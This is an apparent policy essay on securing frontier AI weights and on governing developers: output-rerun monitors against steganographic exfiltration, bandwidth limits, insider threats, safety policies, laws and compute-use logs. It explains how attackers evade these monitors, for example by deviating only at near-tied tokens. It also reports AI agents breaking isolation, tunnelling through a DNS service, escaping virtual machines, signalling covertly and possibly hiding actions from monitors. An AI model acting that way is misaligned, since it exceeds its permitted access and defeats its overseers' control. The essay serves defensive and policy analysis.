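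The limit on outbound bandwidth has to be physical, or at least out of an intruder's reach, because someone who has compromised a machine can easily change its software settings. It also has to cover the whole site. If 100 servers each have a copy of the weights and a separate 1 Mbit/s limit, an intruder who controls all of them can send a different hundredth of the weights from each and finish in less than two days. An intruder can also shrink the file first by rounding 16-bit weights to four bits, which usually lowers the model's quality somewhat but leaves it useful. At 1 Mbit/s, this cuts the transfer time from 185 days to 46.

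For a site used only for training, a tight bandwidth limit is mainly a nuisance, because staff have to move large files some other way and logs and test results compete for the remaining bandwidth. At a site that serves customers, the limit must also leave room for the model's output. At 4 bytes per token, 1 Mbit/s is enough for about 31,000 tokens a second. A service that produces a million tokens a second needs 32 Mbit/s for the text alone, and at that rate an attacker could send out 2 TB in under six days. The developer can't lower the limit further without turning customers away, so a limit alone cannot protect a busy service.

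### Checking outputs against a trusted rerun

An intruder on an inference server could smuggle out weights using steganography, which means hiding data in innocent-looking messages. To write each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the server then picks one, partly at random. Where "big" and "large" would both fit, a compromised server could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer would collect the bits from answers that look normal to everyone else.

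*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a model's answers by regenerating them. The model's apparently random choices all follow from a starting number called a seed, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should give the same text. In this design, the gateway between the inference servers and the customers logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, isolated server reruns a random sample of them with a trusted copy of the model, and the security team investigates any significant differences.

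Rerunning a response takes less compute than generating it. The checking server already has the full response, so it can score every position in one pass instead of writing the text token by token, and this typically uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently. The server also needs to check only a sample of messages. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day in 2 KB messages sends 500 million messages. If 1 percent of them carried stolen data, checking one message in 5,000 would find about 1,000 bad ones a day.

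However, honest reruns don't match perfectly. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues found that this affects about 2 percent of tokens, which lets an attacker disguise some altered tokens as rounding differences.

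They therefore estimate how likely an honest server with that seed would have been to send each token, and accept the token if the estimate is above a threshold. This limits the leak however the attacker encodes the data. If $n$ tokens are acceptable at some position, the attacker's choice there can carry at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. If 2 percent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the limit averages 0.02 bits per token.

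For the largest model the team tested, the estimate mistakenly gave about 0.1 percent of honest tokens the highest possible suspicion score. The team added a second test, which checks whether the token was among the model's own top candidates. A token that fails only the first test counts as suspicious, and one that fails both counts as dangerous.

The experiments used four open models with about 3 billion to 30 billion weights, 500 prompts from a collection of real chats, and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checks cut the information an attacker could send unflagged to under 0.5 percent, which would slow a theft by a factor of at least 200. Stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of traffic a day would take over 200 days instead of about one. With the same slowdown, stealing the 2 TB model through the million-token service would take a little over three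 years instead of six days.

The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10<sup>-2</sup>, or one token in 100, while its list of contributions gives 10<sup>-2</sup> percent, or one in 10,000. For 500-token answers, the first rate would mean up to five false flags per answer, and the second would mean one in every 20 answers. Even the lower rate would produce more flags than a security team could investigate individually. Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to decide how many flags should raise an alarm.

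A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), deals with that decision by keeping a running score of the evidence across many answers. The score starts at 1 and triggers an alarm at 200. It can rise when an answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and fall when an answer doesn't. If honest traffic keeps behaving as it did during calibration, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs.

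They tested the method on four open models against two kinds of attacker. Each case used 1,000 streams of 250 answers, resampled from recorded ones. An attacker who doesn't know the seed can't tell which token the rerun will produce, and the monitor caught every such stream after a median of six to 14 answers, depending on the model. An attacker who knows the seed can deviate only at near-ties, where honest servers also deviate. The monitor caught this attacker reliably on only two of the four models, and only at the faster leak rates. It raised no false alarms in these tests.

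They also ran the 2025 rule with an alarm set to go off at the first dangerous token. It went off on 98 to 100 percent of honest streams but never on the attacker without the seed, whose tokens were all among the model's top candidates. This is a crude way to use the rule, which came without an alarm policy, but it shows that a bound on leaked bits does not by itself provide a working alarm.

At the measured leak rates, an attacker who controls every server in the million-token service and uses every answer would need the following times to extract the weights.

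| Hidden data per token | Example | Time to leak 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | The server sends raw weights in place of text | 5.8 days |
| 1 bit | A free choice between two tokens at every position | 185 days |
| 0.18 bits | Attacker without the seed, Qwen3-32B; alarm after a median of nine answers | 2.8 years |
| 0.03 bits | Attacker with the seed, Qwen3-30B-A3B; no alarm within 250 answers | 17 years |

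Stealing the weights through the undetected channel would take seventeen years, and the model will be out of date in two. Output checking therefore protects weights because they are so large. The same channel could carry a 32-byte encryption key in about 8,400 tokens, though, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent the theft of small secrets.

More calibration data would probably help detect the slow leaks. The team calibrated each monitor on only 125 honest answers and, to be safe, assumed the highest rate of false signals consistent with them. Under their formula, even a type of mismatch that never appeared in those answers has an assumed rate of 5.6 percent, so an attacker could cause one such mismatch in every 18 answers without adding to the evidence of a leak. With 12,500 honest answers, which a large developer produces in moments, the assumed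 rate would fall to about 0.06 percent.

These controls depend on parts of the system that the attacker must not control. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the checking server is uncompromised, the logs cannot be altered, the choice of answers to check is secret, and there is no other way to get the weights out of the data center. An accomplice can also send prompts that produce unusually many near-ties, which would give the attacker more room to hide data and break the assumption that traffic still looks as it did during calibration. Both papers tested models far smaller than those at the frontier, so the results could be quite different for a frontier service.

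### People on the inside

Vetting, access limits and two-person approval are meant to stop employees from reaching the weights. In an October 2026 case, an OpenAI engineer allegedly targeted conversations instead. Federal prosecutors charged the engineer with illegally intercepting oral communications after the company found a hidden recorder in a San Francisco conference room. According to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026), a team that searches for surveillance equipment discovered it on 30 September. OpenAI said the engineer had planned to place more.

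The criminal complaint, as reported in KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), says he had been near the room about half a dozen times in September without authority to use it. The room had no camera at the time. OpenAI then installed one, and the FBI says it filmed him checking behind the television where the device had been. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

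No court has tested these claims. On 19 October, a judge ordered the engineer held without bail as a flight risk, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but the complaint does not allege spying. The L.A. Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reported that his lawyer denies any foreign involvement.

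If the allegations are true, none of the controls on weights would have caught him, because he wasn't touching the weights. A recorder can capture research plans, algorithmic insights, and perhaps the names of the people who can approve access, but not 2 TB of weights. A physical search found the device about two days after it was installed, partly through good timing.

Written rules on insiders rarely mention that cutting off a suspect at once limits the damage but also warns him. Khaleej Times reported that OpenAI gradually reduced the engineer's access to systems and offices, then suspended it, and coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI. This gradual approach is safe only if the company can restrict one person's access quickly and precisely, which is much easier if he had little access to begin with.

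### AI systems on the inside

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, are becoming insiders too. They need accounts on the cluster to write code and run experiments, and some are now very good at finding software flaws. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls isolating them and broke into other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

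The main worry since then has been what agents might do to other people's computers. But if an agent can reach the internet from a research machine, weights could leave by the same route, whether the agent acts on its own or on a thief's instructions.

Some of the controls for people also work for AI agents. An agent can work with temporary access to one task's files, and its actions are easier to record than a person's. Two-person approval works less well for agents. If a second copy of the same model reviews the first one's requests, both may have the same flaw, which removes most of the benefit of an independent review.

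OpenAI responded in August 2026 with closer monitoring. Help Net Security described automated classifiers that inspect every token a model produces while using tools and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, and are supposed to pause the work if they can't. The system adds an estimated 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it monitors. OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements for research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

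On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to identify the author of a blog post without internet access. It found that the internet address lookup service was forwarding queries outside, and used this to question a public chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the monitor flagged the behaviour in under 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. In that time, a 1 Gbit/s link can carry 1.1 TB, more than half of the 2 TB model, while a 1 Mbit/s link can carry 1.1 GB. A bandwidth limit therefore gives staff more time to intervene before all the weights could be copied out.

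OpenAI paused its frontier training and resumed it on 1 October. In a statement on 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said that frontier models no longer have live internet access during training. They practise on a stored copy of parts of the web. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, the company tested the new barriers by having teams of its most capable hacking agents try to break out, using hundreds of billions of tokens. The agents escaped from virtual machines, which are supposed to keep programs on the same computer apart, and found ways to signal to one another through hardware timing. The research on output checking assumes that such hidden signals are absent.

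The environment still isn't fully cut off. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI had kept some connections for measurements, logging and identity checks, and that its agents found weaknesses in almost every one of those services. The connections that let staff watch the system are also ways out of it. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that physically separating data centers from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would be worth it.

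OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that its agents could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. That is encouraging, but the company was testing its own defences. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several other vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that neither had verified the fixes.

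## The case for developers' own commitments backed by law

A security standard only works if a developer's engineers can apply it to the systems they run. Developers therefore have a good claim to set their own security measures, because they know where the copies of their weights are, which experiments need access to them, and which controls their researchers will be tempted to work around. On this view, a developer should publish the measures it will take and face legal penalties if it doesn't follow them, but the law should leave most of the engineering to the company.

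Supporters also argue that good practices spread through competition. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks recruits who chose the company for a particular safety practice to give that reason to the firms they turned down, and that those firms almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they fit in. A further problem with weight security is that recruits can compare published promises but can't see the defences behind them.

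### What the developers promised

METR introduced the idea of a published safety policy in 2023. By December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 companies had one, and all the policies except that of Naver, a South Korean company, covered the security of weights. Most of the policies require the developer to strengthen protection if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous capability.

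The table compares five of these policies as they stood at the end of 2025.

| Developer and policy | What triggers stronger security | Standard promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, or that could automate junior AI research | Protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, but not against the most determined states |
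| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "Appropriate" security controls during development |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | A "critical capability level", for example in AI research | A recommended level on RAND's scale, from SL2 to SL4 |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | A model that Meta rates as high or critical risk | Access for a small group, with protection against hacking and exfiltration |
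| xAI, Risk Management Framework | No specific trigger | Enough protection to stop a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state |

Google DeepMind's promise is the easiest to test because it uses a public scale. The company recommended SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of an AI research team, while the SL5 Task Force calls for SL5 for a lab in that position. xAI's standard left out state attackers. OpenAI's term "appropriate" could mean almost anything, although the company listed the kinds of control it had in mind.

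Anthropic and OpenAI both said that outside experts would test or audit their security, but neither has published an independent grade, so the public can't tell whether they have kept their promises.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine elements found across these policies, and none is a record of compute use. Anthropic's policy came closest, because it required new tests once a model had used four times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as the last one tested. Anthropic therefore had to measure the compute used in its training runs, but it didn't have to show anyone the measurements or account for how it used the rest of its cluster.

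### Anthropic delays a training run

In autumn 2026, Anthropic put off a major training run, partly to protect its weights better. On 26 October, it disclosed in the filing for its stock market listing that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a new frontier model. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported a delay of more than a month to guard against theft of weights and intellectual property. Anthropic also warned in the filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

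Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November, Amodei announced in his essay that pretraining would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes his aim to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Alignment here means how reliably the model behaves as its developer intends. Amodei said the company was not responding to a safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred, and that it would extend the delay if its progress by January was not good enough.

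Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives the fullest account of the security work. Anthropic has:

- set up highly restricted clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, with plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets
- found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems
- begun to replace software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helps to write
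- moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and started to move over 100 more, including some senior technical leaders.

The restricted clusters resemble the divided network in the draft SL5 standard. Replacing outside software removes some ways to attack through suppliers, although the new code will have its own flaws. Amodei called the scale of the 18,000 fixes typical of what AI tools are now finding across the industry, but it is unclear how many of these flaws would have helped a thief reach the weights.

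Amodei presented the delay as a real sacrifice. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him calling it "very substantial in a race" in which the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Some outside evidence supports this. METR spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If all progress stopped for six weeks at that rate, Anthropic would lose about as much improvement as it made in 12 weeks a year earlier.

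But smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic announced two updated models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The company did hold back the general release of some other advanced models. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, it was waiting for better systems to detect and prevent misuse.

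Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the wait as part of an effort to prevent AI from improving its successors without human involvement.

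Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's delay, because they never saw the original November date and will not see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The article still accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This supports the case for legal backing, since the penalty for lying to investors persuaded a critic who would not have taken Anthropic's word alone.

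The same critic found nothing in the essay about who checks the 14 days or logs which jobs used the new model. The delay and the waiting period both limit which jobs run and when, so a usage log could provide evidence of compliance. A verifier would look for a very large training job before January, and for jobs that used the new model during its first two weeks. The second search would be harder because someone would have to decide whether each job was safety research.

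### What the law adds

California's SB 53 closely matches the developers' position. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the law as requiring a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A developer that breaks a commitment in its framework therefore breaks the law. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model.

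The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code is also more specific than California's law about what a security promise must contain.

| Measure | Date | Security of weights | Records of compute use | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer | No usage log | The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but there is no compulsory audit |
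| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A published framework, on much the same lines as California's | No usage log | No compulsory audit |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025; the EU's powers to enforce the underlying law began in August 2026 | The developer must state which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state | The compute used to train each model, which regulators can request | Outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions |

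The EU's compute figure covers the training of one model, so it would not reveal a second training run, a large set of experiments or heavy internal use of a finished model. The gap may be wider in the United States. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog, discussing what federal agencies could do with their present powers, wrote that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation. A blog comment is weak evidence about the law, but this one is consistent with the California and New York rules.

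The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, calls for an outside auditor. It also covers internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a signatory that dismissed its auditor would face only embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval.

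The laws that bind US developers don't require an audit, and the accord that asks for one isn't binding. The fines for breaking those laws can also be small relative to a developer's revenue. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. By contrast, the EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, about $2 billion for a company with four such quarters.

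SB 53 also leaves the developer to choose what to promise. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for it, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as evidence that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". The reason may be innocent, since a company has good grounds to keep its more ambitious aims out of a text that exposes it to fines. But this still counts against the position, because a legal duty to keep every promise encourages developers to promise less.

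### RAND's four models of compliance

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US security regimes in other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and draws on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It concludes that a regime needs a capable body to run it, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. If any of these is weak, more firms fail to comply.

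They then sketched four models for AI. The ratings in the last column are the researchers' judgements, since none of these regimes existed for them to measure.

| Model | Who runs it | How it checks developers | What happens to those that fail | Security, compliance, burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | Audits, inspections, quarterly risk reports, government attempts to break in, protected whistleblowers | Corrective plans, rising penalties, public disclosure, suspension of operations | High, high, high |
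| Authorisation for federal use | The federal procurement system | Incident reports, regular scans for vulnerabilities, periodic outside audits | Corrective plans, loss of authorisation to supply the government | Medium, medium, medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers and other interested parties | Incident reports, regular scans, periodic outside audits | Corrective plans, public disclosure, loss of the certificate | Medium-low, medium-low, low |
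| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | No common check | Only what the market imposes | Low, low, low |

In the last model, the government shares intelligence about threats, helps write standards, and gives developers more access to its staff vetting and its penetration testers (people authorized to try to break into systems). A small company would welcome this help, and it could do some good quickly, but each company would still decide how much security to buy.

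Industry certification is the closest of the four to the developers' position. Mitch and colleagues think that companies might follow rules they helped write more faithfully than rules imposed on them, and that their engineers would keep the requirements realistic. But a consortium needs members, and some developers may stay out if the standard is demanding, so it is likely to settle for an easier one.

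Of the four models, only government-enforced standards include defence against states as an explicit goal. They also cost the most, and Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could keep out small firms and harm US competitiveness. They don't recommend one model for every case, but they say strict government standards may be justified if policymakers expect advanced AI to pose catastrophic risks.

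SB 53 doesn't fit any of the models. It has legal force, like government-enforced standards, but it sets no common security requirement and provides for no inspections. Of the elements RAND says a regime needs, it has enforcement, though the fine is small, and very little verification.

Amodei himself now wants more than this. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and his essay proposes a federal law with compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outside bodies. Companies would have to assess security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block them if the risk was unacceptable. According to a hostile but detailed summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the tests would include attempts to breach the protections on weights and algorithmic secrets. That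 is close to RAND's strictest model.

Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill, made public in October 2026, that the company had been promoting in Congress. The draft would let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Poorly protected weights would rarely meet this test before someone stole them. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Two days after the first press report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the language on state law. Amodei's essay says states should be free to go further in most areas.

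### When a developer changes its mind

A company can change a policy it wrote itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Its earlier policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change removes the pledge in a close race, when a company is most tempted to neglect safeguards.

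Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. In his November essay, Amodei similarly calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. A developer also needs to be able to correct its policy. Nobody in 2023 knew which controls would matter in 2026, and a company bound to an outdated list would waste money following it.

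The argument about rivals is reasonable for pauses in general but less convincing for weight security. A developer that saves six weeks by leaving its weights poorly protected may lose its whole lead to the competitor it was worried about. Developers also don't need complete freedom to correct mistakes. A law could let them change their methods freely but require a regulator's approval before they lowered the standard of protection.

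The delay in November counts in the developers' favour. After reading the October filing, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access) but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying a major run without waiting for anyone else. This shows that a developer can act on its own judgement to its own disadvantage, but not that the public can depend on developers to do so, because Anthropic could have started the run in November without breaking any law.

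Outsiders also have trouble checking what developers say about models they have already built. In *From Claim to Check*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators. Readers could verify only 21 percent of them, or about 13, from the information released with each claim. The others could not be verified, mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the test was not fully described, or readers lacked the material needed to repeat it.

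These claims were about performance, safety and reliability, so the result doesn't measure honesty about weight security. The paper was also a proof of concept with its own scoring scheme, and a claim that failed may still be true. But the finding is discouraging. Performance claims ought to be among the easier ones to check, because a company can publish its test questions without helping anyone break into its systems.

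Developers have their best reply on security, where much has to stay secret because a full account of how a company protects its weights would help a thief. Ambiguous wording about the location of a key server, for example, is a sensible precaution. But this justifies keeping details from the public, not from an inspector who has agreed to keep them confidential. A developer could still publish the class of attacker it claims to withstand, the date of the last outside test and whether it passed, without revealing how its defences work.

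Someone also has to be able to act on a bad result. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between METR's monitoring of Anthropic and the supervision of banks. Bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, while METR can only report what it finds. More broadly, Karpf argues that the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself because its moral concerns conflict with its financial interests. Amodei (2026) had conceded part of this in September, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

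Developers therefore have the strongest case for choosing their own methods. Anthropic's engineers are better placed than a legislature to decide how to divide a cluster or which supplier's software to replace. But the company bears only part of the harm from a theft, so they are not well placed to decide how much protection the rest of the world needs. The law should set the minimum level of protection for each class of model and require an outside test, with penalties large enough to matter to a company of this size. None of the three laws in the table does all of this for weight security, and none requires the usage log that would let an outsider check whether a developer has paused as promised.

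## The case for audited disclosure of how compute is used

An outsider needs records of the jobs run on a developer's chips to check a promise such as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new models. In November 2026, three writers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposed that developers keep such records and publish a summary. Under their proposal, called verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), a company regularly reports how it divides its compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and an outside auditor checks the report.

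Lifland (2026) gave the reasons for verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD) on 10 November in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) published a procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Lifland, Dean and Larsen all see VCAD as a first step toward pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI systems reach a given level of capability.

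People who doubt that pacing is wise may still want records of compute use. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They would set thresholds for dangerous automated research and give any company that crossed one an incentive to move resources into safer work. They say this option will be impossible to use without preparation now, so they want governments and the public to see more of what happens inside the companies.

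### Why limits on research need these records

Lifland claims that nearly every limit on AI research short of switching off the chips needs VCAD, including limits that aren't written in terms of compute. A company can evade almost any of these limits by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. An auditor therefore has to check that the company divides its known compute as it claims, and that it isn't using any other compute.

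A rule could require a company to wait before using a new model in its own research. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei has suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days for future legislation. According to Lifland, an auditor verifying the wait must establish that no internal job runs the new model, which requires telling internal jobs from customers' jobs. The auditor must also rule out research done through an outside account and passed back to the company, and must account for every chip.

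Rules about safeguards have the same problem. If the law requires a monitor on every research agent, an inspector may find that the monitor works on three clusters and never hear about a fourth. Lifland adds that such rules need a fallback for companies that haven't met them, such as a halt to large training runs, and somebody has to verify the halt as well.

He rates his confidence in these arguments as medium, and "nearly every" is probably too broad, because if a rule requires a test before a model goes on sale, anyone can see when the sale begins. The claim is much stronger for models that a company uses only internally, since there is no public event to check against.

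Lifland's other reason concerns delays to training runs. While a run is delayed, researchers keep finding better algorithms, and the run benefits from all of them when it starts. He calls these unused improvements a software overhang. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cited, a six-week delay such as Anthropic's lets the same run start with algorithms about 13 percent more efficient. A longer delay could lead to a sudden burst of progress, and a thief could steal the unused techniques before the run starts.

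Slowing algorithmic progress too requires limiting the experiments that produce it. These experiments are smaller and far more numerous than the big training runs, so limiting them means limiting how a company uses its whole cluster. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* similarly recommends a hard cap on the compute companies put into internal research. It finds six-month pauses in training, taxes on tokens and bans on new data centers unattractive by themselves.

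Holding back software while chips accumulate creates its own danger. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises another AI Futures Project plan, under which the United States and China would pause software progress while building up huge amounts of compute. If the deal collapsed, that compute would make the burst of progress that followed much faster. A company that moves chips from research to customers creates a smaller version of this risk, because it can move them back. VCAD can't prevent it from doing so, but with a report every two weeks, outsiders would find out within weeks.

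### What goes into the log

Dean and Larsen start with a database that covers all the compute a company uses. Every entry includes the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of workload.

| Workload | User | Model | Data | Text of prompts and answers | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Owner of the job | Not listed | Code and datasets | Not listed | Links to the jobs and agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
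| External inference (customers) | API key or login | Yes | Tokens | Yes, unless the customer has zero data retention | Whether it feeds into training |
| Internal inference (staff and agents) | API key | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with the same exception | Link to the AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with the same exception for what it reads | Link to the workloads it monitors |

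An ordinary scheduler already records each job's owner, chips and times. Auditable records would mainly add the model, the data and the links between jobs. The links matter because AI agents now start jobs themselves. If a researcher asks an agent to improve a training method and the agent launches 300 experiments, the links let an auditor trace all 300 to that request instead of guessing the purpose of each.

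Dean and Larsen illustrate the log with these invented entries:

| Workload | User | Chip | GPU-hours | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | mchen | GB200 | 96,000 | | train.py, web-mix-v9 |
| External inference | A customer's API key | TPU v7 | 310 | m5 | 41 million tokens |
| External inference | A customer's login | Trainium2 | 0.4 | m5-mini | 52,000 tokens |
| Internal inference | An internal API key | H100 | 45 | m6-preview | 6.2 million tokens |
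| Monitoring | safeguards | H100 | 8 | misuse-clf-3 | 41 million tokens |
| R&D | rlopez | GB200 | 12,400 | | evals.py, rl-envs-v2 |

The largest entry is 240,000 times the size of the smallest. An auditor could examine big research jobs one by one, but would have to sample the customers' requests. The auditor could also use some entries to help confirm others. For example, the misuse classifier read 41 million tokens, the same number as in the first customer's traffic, and a link between the two entries would show whether the classifier was checking that traffic.

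For customers, the user field identifies an account, not the person using it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some attempts to misuse AI models involve stolen business credentials, in which case the log would identify the victim of the theft.

### From log entries to published percentages

The company next converts all its GPU-hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the workloads into categories, partly with software and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen's example company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D (research that makes AI more capable), 19 percent for serving customers, and small shares for other categories.

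The following invented records would produce those figures. They cover two weeks at a company with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That gives about 100 million H100-hours, so each million hours is one percent of the total. The conversion ratios are rounded and roughly follow the chips' top speeds at 16-bit precision.

| What ran | Chip-hours | Ratio | H100-hours | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
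| Training runs and experiments | 20 million on GB200 | 2.5 | 50 million | Capabilities R&D |
| Models helping with that research | 14 million on H100 | 1 | 14 million | Capabilities R&D |
| Customers' requests | 7 million on TPU v7 | 2.3 | 16.1 million | Serving customers |
| Customers' requests | 7 million on Trainium2 | 0.7 | 4.9 million | Serving customers |
| Checks for misuse | 4 million on H100 | 1 | 4 million | Safeguard classifiers |
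| Safety research | 1.6 million on GB200 | 2.5 | 4 million | Non-capabilities R&D |
| Nothing | 2.8 million on GB200 | 2.5 | 7 million | Idle |

The 21 million hours for customers here combine two shares from Dean and Larsen's example. Serving customers takes 19 percent, and customer traffic that feeds back into capabilities, for instance because the company trains on the answers, takes another 2 percent. Their definition makes the second share part of the first, but their published shares add up to 100 percent only if the two are counted separately. The total for capabilities is then 66 percent, a figure they also use.

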